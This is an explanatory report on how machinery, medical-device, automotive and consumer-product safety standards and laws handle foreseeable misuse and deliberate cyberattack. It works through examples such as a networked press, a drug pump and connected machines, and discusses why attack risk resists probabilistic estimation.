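The Regulation states what a manufacturer must achieve but gives little technical detail, so CENELEC is writing a standard, EN 50742, to supply it. The public draft, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), went out for comment in December 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, CENELEC had dealt with the comments by 5 October 2026 and sent a final draft to the national bodies for the last vote. Following the standard gives a manufacturer no presumption of conformity with the Regulation until CENELEC publishes it and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

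The public draft keeps ISO's order, so the designer carries out a safety assessment under ISO 12100 before a threat assessment. The designer must also describe the security context, which is the protection expected from the machine's surroundings, such as a locked building or a trusted network. The remedies also follow ISO's order, ending with instructions for the user on how to compensate for any remaining weakness.

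CENELEC excludes the likelihood of being a target from the threat assessment, although a safety engineer would normally consider it. This likelihood "shall not be relevant for the threat assessment" because nobody can predict whether someone will try to exploit a particular weakness. A manufacturer of dough mixers, for example, can't dismiss a threat by arguing that nobody would attack one. The designer instead estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed, based on the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and the machine's exposure, which together make up the "attack potential".

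The designer then gives each safety function one of four levels, according to the attack potential and the harm at stake.

| Level | Attack potential | Main protection in the public draft |
|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | None: the safety system is completely isolated | No additional measures |
| SRSL1 | Low | Authentication, authorisation for changes, integrity checks at start-up, detection of physical tampering |
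| SRSL2 | Moderate | As for SRSL1, plus periodic integrity checks, stricter checks on input and proof of where safety software came from |
| SRSL3 | Significant or critical, for example with an internet connection | Unique authentication, privileges tied to roles, cryptographic integrity checks and a secure start-up process |

If the possible harm is reversible, the designer may sometimes choose the next level down. The level descriptions are not quite consistent with the rule about targets, because they refer to how likely an attack is to occur. A designer presumably has to read this as the likelihood that an attempted attack will succeed.

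The machine must also log changes to safety software and settings, keep the log for at least five years and protect it from tampering. Where a digital record isn't reasonably practicable, a seal that breaks when someone opens a cover is enough. Interventions that change none of the listed data don't have to be recorded, so the log may omit failed attempts. It is therefore more useful for reconstructing an accident than for detecting an attack that hasn't yet succeeded.

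Manufacturers who already work to IEC 62443 may follow that series instead. CENELEC accepts both routes equally, but they may differ in strictness. The IEC 62443 route mostly requires security level 2, which the series describes as protection against people with simple means, few resources and low motivation. On the other route, a press connected to the internet would probably need the highest level. The IEC 62443 route also requires a full secure development process, which makes up some of the difference, but it is hard to judge how much.

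The revision of ISO 12100 has gone less smoothly. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that two drafts failed to win approval and a third went out for comment on 1 August 2026, so the 2010 edition was still current. The new draft mentions cybersecurity in its scope, defines the term, and lists measures such as remote access control, network isolation and event logging. It explains that a security breach creates no new hazards but should count as a possible trigger for hazardous events. If adopted, the draft would add attack to the main machine safety standard as a cause of danger, but still not as a kind of misuse.

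The draft also deletes a sentence from the clause on defeating safeguards. That sentence, in the 2010 edition, tells designers to identify where safety functions are not separate from a machine's other functions, and to determine how far people can access them. Few other parts of the 2010 edition come close to addressing intrusion, and the new security clause may be meant to replace the sentence. The committee could still change any of this before publication.

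### A networked press

A hypothetical press that bends metal sheets, fed by hand by an operator, shows how the rules fit together. An interlocked guard keeps hands out while the tool closes, and software limits the closing speed to 10 millimetres a second. The tool travels 60 millimetres, which takes six seconds at that speed. The press is on the factory network so that the manufacturer can service it remotely.

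The operator finds it slow to open and close the guard for every sheet and can't see the bend line through it, so they tape a spare actuator into the switch. The control system then registers the guard as closed when it is open. This is reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer should have identified the motive for bypassing the guard when listing the tasks at the press, and could have fitted a transparent guard or one that opens by itself at the end of each stroke. If a motive remained, a coded switch would prevent the use of a spare actuator, as long as each switch accepted only its own. The control system could also stop the press if the switch didn't register the guard opening between sheets.

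An intruder then gets in through the remote service connection and raises the speed limit to 100 millimetres a second. ISO's 2018 guidance treats this as a criminal act, not misuse, but advises the manufacturer to consider it. From January 2027 the manufacturer must protect the speed setting, because the press depends on it to meet the safety requirements. An amputation is irreversible and the press can be reached from outside, so the draft EN 50742 points to SRSL3 unless the security context reduces the exposure. A hydraulic valve that physically limits the tool's closing speed to 10 millimetres a second might be a simpler remedy, because no one can alter the valve over a network.

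Bypassing the guard and raising the speed limit are more dangerous together than either is alone. If only the guard is bypassed, the operator has six seconds to pull a hand away. If only the limit is raised, the guard keeps hands out from under the tool. If both happen, the operator has 0.6 seconds. A manufacturer who assumes during the threat assessment that the guard is always in place might conclude that a change of speed can't hurt anybody, and protect the speed setting too weakly. The order that ISO and CENELEC prescribe helps prevent this mistake, provided that the threat assessment includes the foreseeable misuse identified in the safety assessment and doesn't assume that everyone uses the machine correctly.

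Now suppose a supervisor with a valid password raises the limit to 100 millimetres a second to meet a delivery date. This isn't an attack as ISO's 2018 report defines it, because the supervisor isn't trying to gain unauthorised access, and it isn't a malicious attempt by a third party. But section 1.2.1 of the Regulation also requires the manufacturer to prevent operators from changing settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and the Regulation counts anyone who adjusts a machine as an operator. The manufacturer therefore has to make the control system reject the dangerous value, no matter who enters it or why.

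## Where do medical-device rules draw the line?

Medical-device manufacturers must consider reasonably foreseeable deliberate misuse, whatever the user's motive. The usability standard excludes deliberate violations that a better interface could not reasonably prevent, but manufacturers must still include the foreseeable ones in their wider risk assessment. Security has its own methods, and since March 2023 US law has required some of them for devices that can connect to the internet.

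### Two standards for the same behaviour

ISO 14971 is the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Its current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), was the first edition to define reasonably foreseeable misuse. It uses Guide 51's definition, with "manufacturer" in place of "supplier", and adds a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The manufacturer must document the misuse it can foresee and address it through much the same steps as in Guide 51, using its own criteria for acceptable risk.

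ISO's guidance on applying the standard is a separate document, ISO/TR 24971, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023). Under Clause 5.2, foreseeable misuse includes use errors, intentional acts of misuse, and intentional use of a device for a different medical purpose. When users routinely depart from the instructions, the guidance calls for examining causes such as poor working culture or unclear procedures, but not for judging whether the users acted lawfully or in good faith.

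IEC 62366-1 has a narrower subject, the safety of the user interface, which includes everything the user interacts with, such as handles, cables, alarms, screens and the instructions. The current version, IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), divides all use into normal use, which includes mistakes, and abnormal use. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is "beyond any further reasonable means" of risk control through the interface. IEC's examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. A manufacturer can use the usability process to identify abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce its risks.

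In 2020 IEC added a figure that relates these types of use to foreseeable misuse in ISO 14971. Agarwal notes in *ISO14971 concepts reasonably forseeable misuse* that the usability process covers only the use-error part of foreseeable misuse. ISO 14971 covers foreseeable abnormal use. The table shows this division.

| Type of use | Example | Usability process (IEC 62366-1) | Risk management (ISO 14971) |
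|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | A patient takes a new lancet for each blood test | In | In, as intended use |
| Foreseeable use error | A patient misreads a glucose meter and injects insulin when their blood sugar is already low | In | In, as misuse |
| Foreseeable abnormal use | A patient shares a lancet despite understanding the warning | Identified at most | In, as misuse |
| Unforeseeable abnormal use | A surgeon tries out a general-purpose disposable scalpel in experimental microsurgery on nerves | Out | Out |

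The lancet and scalpel examples come from the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device manufacturers, which compared the two standards in March 2025. It argues that an act that has happened once must count as reasonably foreseeable. That seems too strict a reading of "readily predictable", because one freak event may be poor evidence of what other people will do. But the institute makes a fair distinction between failing to anticipate an act and dismissing it as unforeseeable.

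### A lancet, a ventilator and a drug pump

Suppose a patient with diabetes uses a lancet, a small needle for drawing a drop of blood, and then passes it to a relative, although the instructions say that lancets are for single use. Whether this is abnormal use depends on what the patient knew. IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), the text that the 2020 version amends, recommends finding out by interviewing people after a usability test. If they understood the correct use and consciously decided against it, the act is abnormal use. If they didn't know the correct use, the instructions or the training are probably inadequate. The manufacturer must also test that users can perceive and understand a warning before relying on it.

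ISO/TR 24971 discusses a very similar case. The manufacturer of a single-use device warns against reuse, and testing shows that users understand the warning but that some are likely to reuse the device anyway. Such reuse can be abnormal use, which falls outside the usability process, and still be reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer therefore has to evaluate the risk under ISO 14971 and may need measures outside the user interface. For a single-use syringe, the guidance suggests a design that destroys itself after use, a clear indication of first use, and a warning. The equivalent for a lancet would be a needle that locks inside its casing after one prick.

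In the Johner Institute's second example, a hospital technician disables a ventilator's safety alarms because they are distracting. The institute classes this as abnormal use, but it is still foreseeable. ISO/TR 24971 lists disabling alarms among the ways people might misuse a device, "deliberately or not", and includes false alarms among the things manufacturers should consider.

The technician's motive resembles that of a machine operator who tapes down a switch. If false alarms are the problem, the manufacturer could make the alarms more accurate, or let staff silence one alarm for two minutes without disabling the others. Alarms are part of the interface, so if either change is reasonable, the technician's act doesn't yet meet the definition of abnormal use.

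Some protections also work without anyone hearing an alarm. ISO/TR 24971 suggests guarding against excessive air pressure with an over-pressure valve or a blower that cannot deliver high pressure. Neither would help if a breathing tube came loose and the patient received no air. Protecting the patient would then still depend on someone hearing an alarm, perhaps at a nurses' station where the technician can't switch it off.

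The clearest case of malice is someone at the bedside raising the dose on a drug pump to hurt the patient. IEC's examples of abnormal use include sabotage, so the usability process doesn't cover it. ISO/TR 24971 gives "sabotage or tampering with a medical device" as an example of exceptional misuse, whereas ISO's machinery committee excluded sabotage from misuse in 2018 because it is criminal. The word "exceptional" gives a manufacturer some room to argue that tampering is not readily predictable, but that argument would be weak for a pump that can deliver a fatal dose and has a keypad within reach of any visitor.

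Estimating the risk is harder, because the manufacturer has no good way to predict how often people will tamper with its pumps. When it can't estimate the probability of harm, ISO/TR 24971 advises it to evaluate the risk by severity alone. If it can estimate part of the probability, it may divide the calculation in two:

P = P1 × P2

The probability of harm, P, is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, P1, multiplied by the probability that it leads to harm, P2. The manufacturer can set an unknown factor to 1. If one in ten overdoses of a certain size would be fatal, P2 is 0.1, and setting P1 to 1 makes P 0.1 as well. The guidance's example scale classes any probability of 0.001 or higher as "frequent", the highest class, so the manufacturer can't dismiss the risk by asserting that poisoners are rare.

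Setting P1 to 1 greatly exaggerates the risk, since most pumps will never be tampered with. ISO therefore recommends this shortcut when the other factor makes the risk either clearly negligible or clearly in need of reduction. The risk of a fatal overdose needs reducing, so the manufacturer should first try to prevent the tampering, for example with a locked keypad, or stop it from harming the patient. If it can do neither, it should make the harm less severe, for example by limiting how much the pump can deliver in an hour.

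### Should the definition depend on what a designer can control?

The Johner Institute finds three conditions in the definition of abnormal use: the user acts deliberately, the act violates normal use, and the manufacturer can hardly control the risk. The institute complains that the committees' reason for including controllability "remains a secret". A plausible reason is that usability engineers can make a warning easier to notice or a button harder to confuse with its neighbour, but can do little about a person who has understood the warning and rejects it.

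The word "further" in the definition also limits the exemption. A manufacturer can't declare a deliberate act abnormal just because the user was at fault. It must first have taken all the reasonable measures that the interface allows.

The disadvantage is that the scope of the standard depends on the available remedy. To decide whether an act is abnormal use, the manufacturer has to consider how a different interface might prevent it, which is much of the analysis the exemption is supposed to make unnecessary. The same behaviour can also be reclassified when a new remedy appears. If a cheap self-locking lancet comes onto the market, sharing a lancet may no longer be beyond reasonable control. Guide 51 also expects committees to respond to affordable improvements, but under that guide an improvement changes which risks are tolerable without changing which behaviour the designer has to consider.

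The boundary of the interface is also unclear. IEC includes the physical parts that a user handles. On that view, a self-locking needle is an interface measure, and if it is a reasonable one, sharing a lancet isn't abnormal use. ISO seems to assume a narrower interface in its example of the single-use device, since it considers further measures outside the interface.

IEC's interview is easier to apply than the definition, but it omits controllability. The tester asks only whether the user understood the correct use and decided against it. The ventilator technician would have to answer yes, and a tester who stopped there wouldn't learn about the false alarms. Under the definition, a deliberate violation that a better interface could reasonably prevent isn't abnormal use. A note in the IEC text treats such an "intended but erroneous action" as a use error, which should keep it inside the usability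 process.

These problems do limited harm if the manufacturer transfers foreseeable abnormal use to its ISO 14971 file, and a note to IEC's definition includes a reminder to consider controls outside the interface. However, Agarwal reports that manufacturers commonly adopt IEC 62366-1, and considers its lack of guidance on assessing or reducing the risks of abnormal use a significant gap. A manufacturer that treats its usability file as a complete list of misuse could overlook all three cases above. The 2021 CEN and CENELEC guidance makes that mistake easier because it compares abnormal use with "abuse", which designers may mostly ignore. ISO 14971 does not allow designers to ignore foreseeable abnormal use.

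### How a security weakness becomes a hazard

The scope of ISO 14971 includes risks from "data and systems security". According to Annex F of ISO/TR 24971, security is included so that readers don't mistakenly think it needs a separate risk process, although manufacturers may also use specialised security standards. The annex also relates security terms to safety terms. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and a threat corresponds to the event, or series of events, that exploits it and leads to a hazardous situation.

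Clause 5.4.6 describes three ways this can happen. A loss of confidentiality reveals a patient's health information. A loss of integrity can make a device malfunction or display the wrong laboratory results. A loss of availability stops staff from using a function, or the whole device, when they need it.

Annex F applies this to an infusion pump, which delivers fluids or drugs into the body. The manufacturer has left a network port open unnecessarily, and an intruder uses it to change the dose settings. The hazardous situation is that the pump holds incorrect dosage data and doesn't deliver the infusion as intended. The patient deteriorates or dies. In other examples, an intruder uses an open port to shut a device down with ransomware, which delays treatment, or to obtain health records. Disclosure of those records can also cause physical harm if an insurer refuses cover and the patient goes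 without treatment.

Once the dose is wrong, the analysis is the same as for tampering with the pump at the bedside. The earlier steps differ because an intruder can use a published vulnerability without being in the room. ISO/TR 24971 warns that after a vulnerability is published on the internet, the probability of exploitation can quickly change from "remote" to "every time".

Security measures can also endanger patients. A password keeps strangers out of a device, but if the device is an automatic defibrillator, which delivers an electric shock to restart a patient's heart, the patient could die because someone forgot the password. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to evaluate the risks that their own control measures create, including measures against attack.

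### What the US regulator recommends

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, recommends a security risk assessment separate from the safety assessment, because the possible harms and the factors to assess may be different. This process differs from ISO's, but less in practice than it sounds, because ISO also accepts that security can require different methods.

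The security assessment starts with a threat model, a systematic account of how someone could compromise the device and the systems around it. The FDA advises manufacturers to treat a hospital network as hostile and to assume that an adversary can alter, block or repeat messages on it. They should also record known vulnerabilities and link each risk in the threat model to tests of the measures against it. Those tests should include abuse and misuse cases, malformed inputs, and attempts to combine several weaknesses. They should also include penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device, and the manufacturer should report how independent the testers are of the device's designers.

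The manufacturer rates each risk by exploitability, because the FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of an incident from historical data or modelling. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case or justify a milder rating that covers the device's whole life. A weakness that a penetration tester has exploited will probably become easier for attackers to exploit as the device ages. The FDA also wants manufacturers to design out every vulnerability that the US government has catalogued as already used by attackers.

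This guidance applies foreseeability to the product as well as to people. If a design doesn't fully address a known vulnerability, the FDA asks the manufacturer to assess it as a reasonably foreseeable risk. A manufacturer that knows its pump has an open port therefore can't dismiss the risk by arguing that nobody would want to attack a hospital. The FDA also partly covers unknown vulnerabilities by treating the exploitation of weak security controls as a reasonably foreseeable way for a device to fail.

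The results then have to reach the people who assess safety. The FDA asks manufacturers to submit their method for transferring security risks into the safety assessment, but it doesn't prescribe one and refers to industry standards for the details. For the infusion pump, the transfer might work like this:

1. The security team finds the open port and rates it as easy to exploit, because it requires no password.
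2. The safety team receives the consequence, a changed dose, and judges that it could kill the patient.
3. The designers close the port, require a login for changes to the dose, and limit the pump's maximum flow.
4. The security team checks what an intruder could still do. The safety team checks whether the login or the flow limit could delay urgent treatment.

Without the second step, the security team might rank the port by the data it exposes and overlook the overdose.

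The manufacturer may leave some of the remaining risk to the hospital, for example by asking it to install a firewall. The FDA accepts this only if the manufacturer has assessed the risk and told users what they need to know. It also suggests including tasks like this in usability tests. In the IEC's terms, a hospital engineer who misunderstands the firewall instructions makes a use error, while one who understands and ignores them is probably engaging in abnormal use.

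### What section 524B makes compulsory

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding, unlike the FDA's guidance. Congress added it in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which are devices that contain software validated, installed or authorised by the manufacturer, can connect to the internet, and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the connection requirement broadly, so a USB port or a Bluetooth radio is enough, even if the manufacturer never intended the device to go online.

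A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device through any of the main approval routes must meet three requirements:

- **A plan for vulnerabilities.** The manufacturer submits a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after sale. The plan must cover coordinated disclosure, in which the manufacturer and the people who find weaknesses agree how to make them public.
- **Secure processes and patches.** The manufacturer maintains processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must issue patches on a justified regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.
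- **A software bill of materials.** The manufacturer lists the device's software components, including commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf ones.

The same duties apply when a manufacturer must submit a modified cyber device for review. Failing to meet the requirement for secure processes and patches is a prohibited act under the statute.

The FDA recommends threat models, the separate security assessment and exploitability ratings but does not require them. A manufacturer that ignores them may still struggle to get its device onto the market, because the FDA treats cybersecurity as part of safety and effectiveness. In one FDA example, alarm software for a nurses' station lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer couldn't supply adequate test data, the FDA would probably refuse to treat the software as equivalent to a product already on sale,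 and the manufacturer could not use that route to market.

Unlike the rule on control systems in the EU's machinery Regulation, Section 524B doesn't limit these duties to foreseeable attacks or to attacks by third parties. But it does little about a nurse who logs in to a pump with a valid password and deliberately sets a lethal dose, because the login works as designed and the nurse exploits no software vulnerability. This is sabotage, so it falls outside the usability process, but the manufacturer has to deal with it under ISO 14971 if it is foreseeable. The manufacturer could limit the dose or require a second nurse to confirm any unusual one. Either measure might delay treatment for a patient who needs a large dose, so the manufacturer has to assess that risk too.

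## Why is attack assessed separately, and how is it joined to safety?

Safety engineers usually predict how often a machine will fail from how often similar machines have failed. This works if failures occur at a fairly steady rate and a fault in one machine doesn't make a fault in the next more likely. Attackers can break both conditions, which is the main reason security has its own methods. Somebody still has to connect the results of the security analysis to the safety assessment. A safety standard can call for a security analysis when attack is foreseeable, two standards can each cover part of the work, or a law can require protection against attack directly.

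### Two faults a year, or 6,000 in a night

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 machines that each run for 2,000 hours a year. In each machine, a random hardware fault makes a tool close unexpectedly about once in ten million hours. The expected number of such events a year is:

10,000 × 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 2

If the faults are independent, the number of events per year follows a Poisson distribution. About one year in seven will have no events, and the probability of ten or more in a year is about one in 20,000. After one event, the manufacturer will usually have some months to find the cause before the next.

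Now suppose 6,000 of the machines are online, all running the same software, and somebody publishes a flaw that lets a stranger close the tool. An attacker who automates the intrusion could reach all 6,000 in one night. Random faults would take 3,000 years to cause as many events. Attacks that use the flaw have no hourly rate, because how long a machine runs has little to do with when somebody decides to attack it.

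The manufacturer could still try to assign a probability. If p is the chance of such an attack in a given year, the expected number of events is 6,000 × p, which equals the two from random faults when p is 1 in 3,000. To know which problem is bigger, the manufacturer would have to know whether p is nearer 1 in 300 or 1 in 30,000, and it has no history of such attacks to base an estimate on.

An attacker can also choose the moment. If operators have their hands under the tool for 5 per cent of the running time, two random closures a year will injure somebody about once in ten years. An attacker who can read the machine's sensors can wait until a hand is there, so the short exposure no longer protects the operators. An attacker may be able to defeat backup systems too. If each of two independent sensors misses one danger in a thousand, both will miss the same danger only once in a million.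 But if both accept the same password, anyone who has it can disable them together.

Better hardware doesn't solve this. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. Its 2025 draft, CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets the lowest target failure rate for a single system in continuous use at one dangerous failure in a billion hours. At that rate, the 10,000 machines would have one random dangerous failure every fifty years, but the software flaw would still expose 6,000 of them.

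### Is probability the wrong concept?

Peter Bernard Ladkin, a system safety specialist who has worked on IEC 61508, thinks so. Ladkin's chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* follows a flaw through five levels:

1. Nobody knows about the flaw. It causes harm only when the system happens to enter the dangerous state by itself, so the ordinary failure rate applies.
2. Somebody knows that the flaw exists, but not what activates it. The chances of harm are unchanged.
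3. Somebody knows what the dangerous state is but can't yet bring it about. The chances are still unchanged, though they could rise quickly if a method is easy to devise.
4. A working method, called an exploit, exists. The chances now depend on whether anyone has the motive, skill and access to use it.
5. Somebody has placed the exploit in the system, and harm depends only on their will and ability to activate it.

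Ladkin argues that engineers should not speak of probability at the last two levels, because they can't estimate the chance that an intruder has just had a row with a lover and wants to do some damage. Ladkin also describes a protective device in a building's electrical system that fails about once a year, a rate accepted in the safety analysis. An intruder reprograms it to fail, the owner resets or replaces it, and the intruder returns the next day. The device now fails daily instead of yearly, although it is as well made as before.

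Ladkin would replace probability with a "possibilistic" measure that combines the severity of the harm with the level the flaw has reached. The measure also includes whether an attacker can use the system's existing services or must alter the system, and whether a person must trigger the harm or it can happen automatically. On this measure, a published exploit raises the risk even if nobody has shown interest in using it.

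Safety engineers can usefully estimate how often operators bypass guards, even though each bypass is a decision, because many operators face the same pressures and behave in similar ways. So the fact that attacks depend on people's decisions does not by itself rule out estimating their likelihood. A stronger objection, which Ladkin makes, is that the likelihood of an attack can change enormously while the engineering stays the same. An estimate that was reasonable one day may be worthless the next because somebody has published an exploit.

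As with attacks, engineers generally can't quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or software. CENELEC's draft of IEC 61508 acknowledges this and lets a designer treat the target rate as achieved if the system meets all the standard's requirements. A programming mistake, like a security flaw, is present in every machine of the same model. But an ordinary bug causes harm only under particular conditions, which usually arise at different times in different factories, whereas an attacker can create the necessary conditions in every connected machine at once.

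### What can stand in for probability?

Data on past attacks is the most obvious substitute. An analyst can estimate how often attackers try and what share of attempts succeed, then multiply the two. This may work reasonably well for common, opportunistic crime, since many criminals use the same tools on many similar victims. A manufacturer can learn little from this about a rare attack on a particular product, because a record of no attacks may only mean that nobody has tried. Attackers also respond to defences, so a fall in attacks on one model may mean that they have moved to another.

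Another substitute is the effort an attack would take. For cars, *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes a scale that rates an attack's feasibility as high if it takes little effort and very low if it takes very high effort. The security evaluation standard ISO/IEC 18045 provides one way to measure effort, based on the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment an attacker would need. The FDA's exploitability ratings for medical devices rest on a similar idea.

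Engineers can investigate how much effort an attack takes directly, for instance by paying skilled testers to attempt a break-in. But effort is a poor guide to how often people will attack. Anyone with a pair of pliers can cut a brake hose, and very few people do. The effort needed can also fall sharply. A skilled team might need a year to find a way to steer a car by radio, but if the team publishes its program, the next person might need only an afternoon.

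The manufacturer can also assume the worst, as ISO's medical-device guidance suggests when nobody can estimate the probability. For the 6,000 connected machines, this clearly favors updating the software, because the potential injuries are serious and the update should be affordable. But if the manufacturer assumes the worst about every weakness, it can't tell which unlikely attack to deal with first. It also has to decide how capable an attacker to assume.

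A working draft from ETSI, intended for standards under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, deals with that problem through explicit assumptions. It says that "everything is hackable if you try hard enough" and asks drafters to state which threats they exclude. For example, they can assume that no state will attack the product and that nobody will use expensive equipment to spy on its hardware. Drafters still rate each remaining threat by likelihood and magnitude, though they may use broad categories instead of numbers.

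A manufacturer can use these effort ratings and worst-case assumptions to decide what to fix, but it can't add a result such as "easy to exploit and possibly fatal" to a rate of two faults a year. The manufacturer therefore needs separate ways of deciding when the risk from faults and the risk from attack are low enough, even if both could cause the same injury.

### A security counterpart to Guide 51

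IEC Guide 120, *Security aspects*, helps committees include security in their standards, much as Guide 51 helps them include safety. The current edition (2023) defines an attack as an attempt, for example, to destroy, alter, disable or steal an asset, gain unauthorised access to it, or make unauthorised use of it. Most of the guide's advice is about writing security standards, but it also covers risk assessment and how security relates to functional safety, which is safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs.

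Ladkin wrote the chapter partly in response to a 2017 draft of this guide, objecting to IEC's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. IEC kept that definition in the 2023 edition, but acknowledged in a note that analysts often can't determine the probability of security risks from statistics the way they do for safety hazards. Committees therefore have a common definition of risk, but they still need another way to estimate the probability of security risks.

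Guide 120 is mainly about electrical and electronic technology. *Guidelines for the inclusion of security aspects in standards* (2009), a draft that ISO and IEC put to a vote in December 2009, was much broader. It called for product standards to consider "deliberate misuse of products" at every stage of a product's life, and included a section on the security of packaging. It took its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse almost word for word from Guide 51. The draft was a direct attempt to bring the cases of the knife and the poisoned medicine into standards work.

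### A trigger inside the safety standard

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, includes deliberate attack in the safety assessment itself. Ladkin's *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces the relevant clauses. Clause 7.4.2.3 requires the analyst to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances. These include faults, reasonably foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". IEC therefore treats malevolent action as separate from misuse but requires the analyst to consider both.

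If the analyst finds that a security threat of this kind is reasonably foreseeable, a security threats analysis should follow. Clause 7.5.2.2 then recommends a vulnerability analysis to decide what security the system needs. In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The analyst must consider malevolent action when identifying hazards, but both later security analyses are only recommended.

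The trigger's weakness is that someone must judge whether an attack is foreseeable before the people who know most about attacks have begun their work. A safety engineer who has never heard of an attack on a boiler controller may conclude in good faith that nobody would attack one, and the risk of attack is then never assessed. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as chemical works, avoids this by requiring a security risk assessment without first asking whether an attack is foreseeable. The design must be resilient against the risks the assessment identifies. The plant's owner may have to carry out the assessment instead of the supplier, because the owner usually knows more about the plant's surroundings.

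Ladkin considers both standards inadequate and compares them with weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House found at nuclear power plants in 2015. Operators had charged their phones from USB ports in the control room, which could let malicious software into the control system. In 1992 a contractor doing remote maintenance had accidentally loaded such software through a private network connection. The operators and the contractor did something convenient or routine that could make an attack possible, without intending one, so both a safety team and a security team would have reason to examine it.

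The third edition of IEC 61508 will keep the same division. IEC's 2026 text confines its requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to other standards for security. In a 2022 message headed *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin complained that the drafters had "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. That is a little harsh, since the hazard analysis must still consider attack, but a designer who finds a threat there will have to turn to other standards for the remedy. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives the expected publication date as early 2027.

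### Two standards for the same car

Road vehicles have separate standards for misuse and attack. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, such as automatic steering that misreads the road. Its scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse and excludes cybersecurity threats. A table in its introduction assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, *Road Vehicles* (2021), which covers the management of cybersecurity risk for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning.

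ISO distinguishes two kinds of misuse in the 2022 standard. Direct misuse can cause dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car doesn't respond to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse. For example, a driver who is supposed to supervise the steering may fall asleep, or a passenger may undo a seat belt.

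But the definition excludes deliberate alterations to the system and any use meant to cause harm. The scope also excludes deliberate actions that "clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. The final draft, which the Danish standards body lists as *Road vehicles*, gave the example of a driver attaching a substitute hand to fool a system that checks for hands on the steering wheel.

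This puts a predictable shortcut outside the misuse standard. The driver probably wants to rest their arms or look at a phone, not to crash. Designers of factory machines treat an operator who fools a guard switch with a spare part as a standard case. The boundary of the exclusion is also unclear, because switching on the motorway function in a town can be just as deliberate. A manufacturer has to decide which of these acts "clearly" violates the intended use, and ISO gives no test in the definition or the scope.

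It is also unclear whether the security standard covers the substitute hand. If a stranger fed false signals to the steering sensor, a security engineer would probably recognise an attack. The driver does much the same thing with a weight, but needs no stolen password, software flaw or network connection, and is entitled to hold the wheel. A security team could include the case by treating the sensor's signal as something to protect from the driver, but it might well not think to, since the driver is usually the person it is trying to protect.

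The manufacturer can still reduce the danger indirectly. The trick results in an inattentive driver, and inattention is foreseeable misuse under ISO 21448. A camera that follows the driver's eyes would help with both the sleeping driver and the substitute hand. But if the manufacturer tests the camera only on people who are tired or distracted, it may never find out how well the camera works against deliberate deception.

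### When the law requires protection against attack

Legislators can avoid the question of whether an attack counts as misuse by requiring protection against it. In an early example, a US rule that followed the Tylenol poisonings of 1982 required manufacturers to package medicines so that tampering would be visible. The seal or barrier had to be distinctive so that it would be hard to replace, and manufacturers had to state on the label what buyers should look for.

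The case for the rule didn't depend on an estimate of the attack rate. Before the poisonings, a manufacturer would probably have estimated the rate from its own records as close to zero. Afterwards, nobody knew whether the next poisoner would appear in a month or never. Because a seal was cheap and the harm was death, assuming the worst case was enough to justify the rule.

Despite the seals, three more people died in New York State and Washington State in 1986 after taking painkiller capsules that contained cyanide. In 1989, the FDA began to require two protective features for hard capsules that the manufacturer hadn't sealed. In 1998, it changed its term for the packaging from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident", which is a weaker claim. Buyers may be able to see that someone has tampered with the package, but the package may not prevent it.

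The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies a similar approach to connected consumer products. It mainly defines a safe product as one that presents no more than minimal acceptable risk in normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. Article 6(1)(g) adds that, where the nature of the product requires it, the assessment must consider the cybersecurity features needed to protect the product from external influences, "including malicious third parties", that could affect its safety.

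Suppose a stranger can switch on a connected heater while a curtain is lying across it. Article 6 makes that possibility relevant to whether the heater is safe, even though the stranger isn't using the heater in any ordinary sense. Unlike the new machinery Regulation, it doesn't require the malicious attempt to be reasonably foreseeable. It doesn't mention users, but it includes third parties only as an example of an external influence. An owner who deliberately overrides the heater's temperature limit is harder to describe as external. The General Product Safety Regulation, which contains Article 6, applies only to risks that more specific EU laws don't cover, and it excludes medicines altogether.

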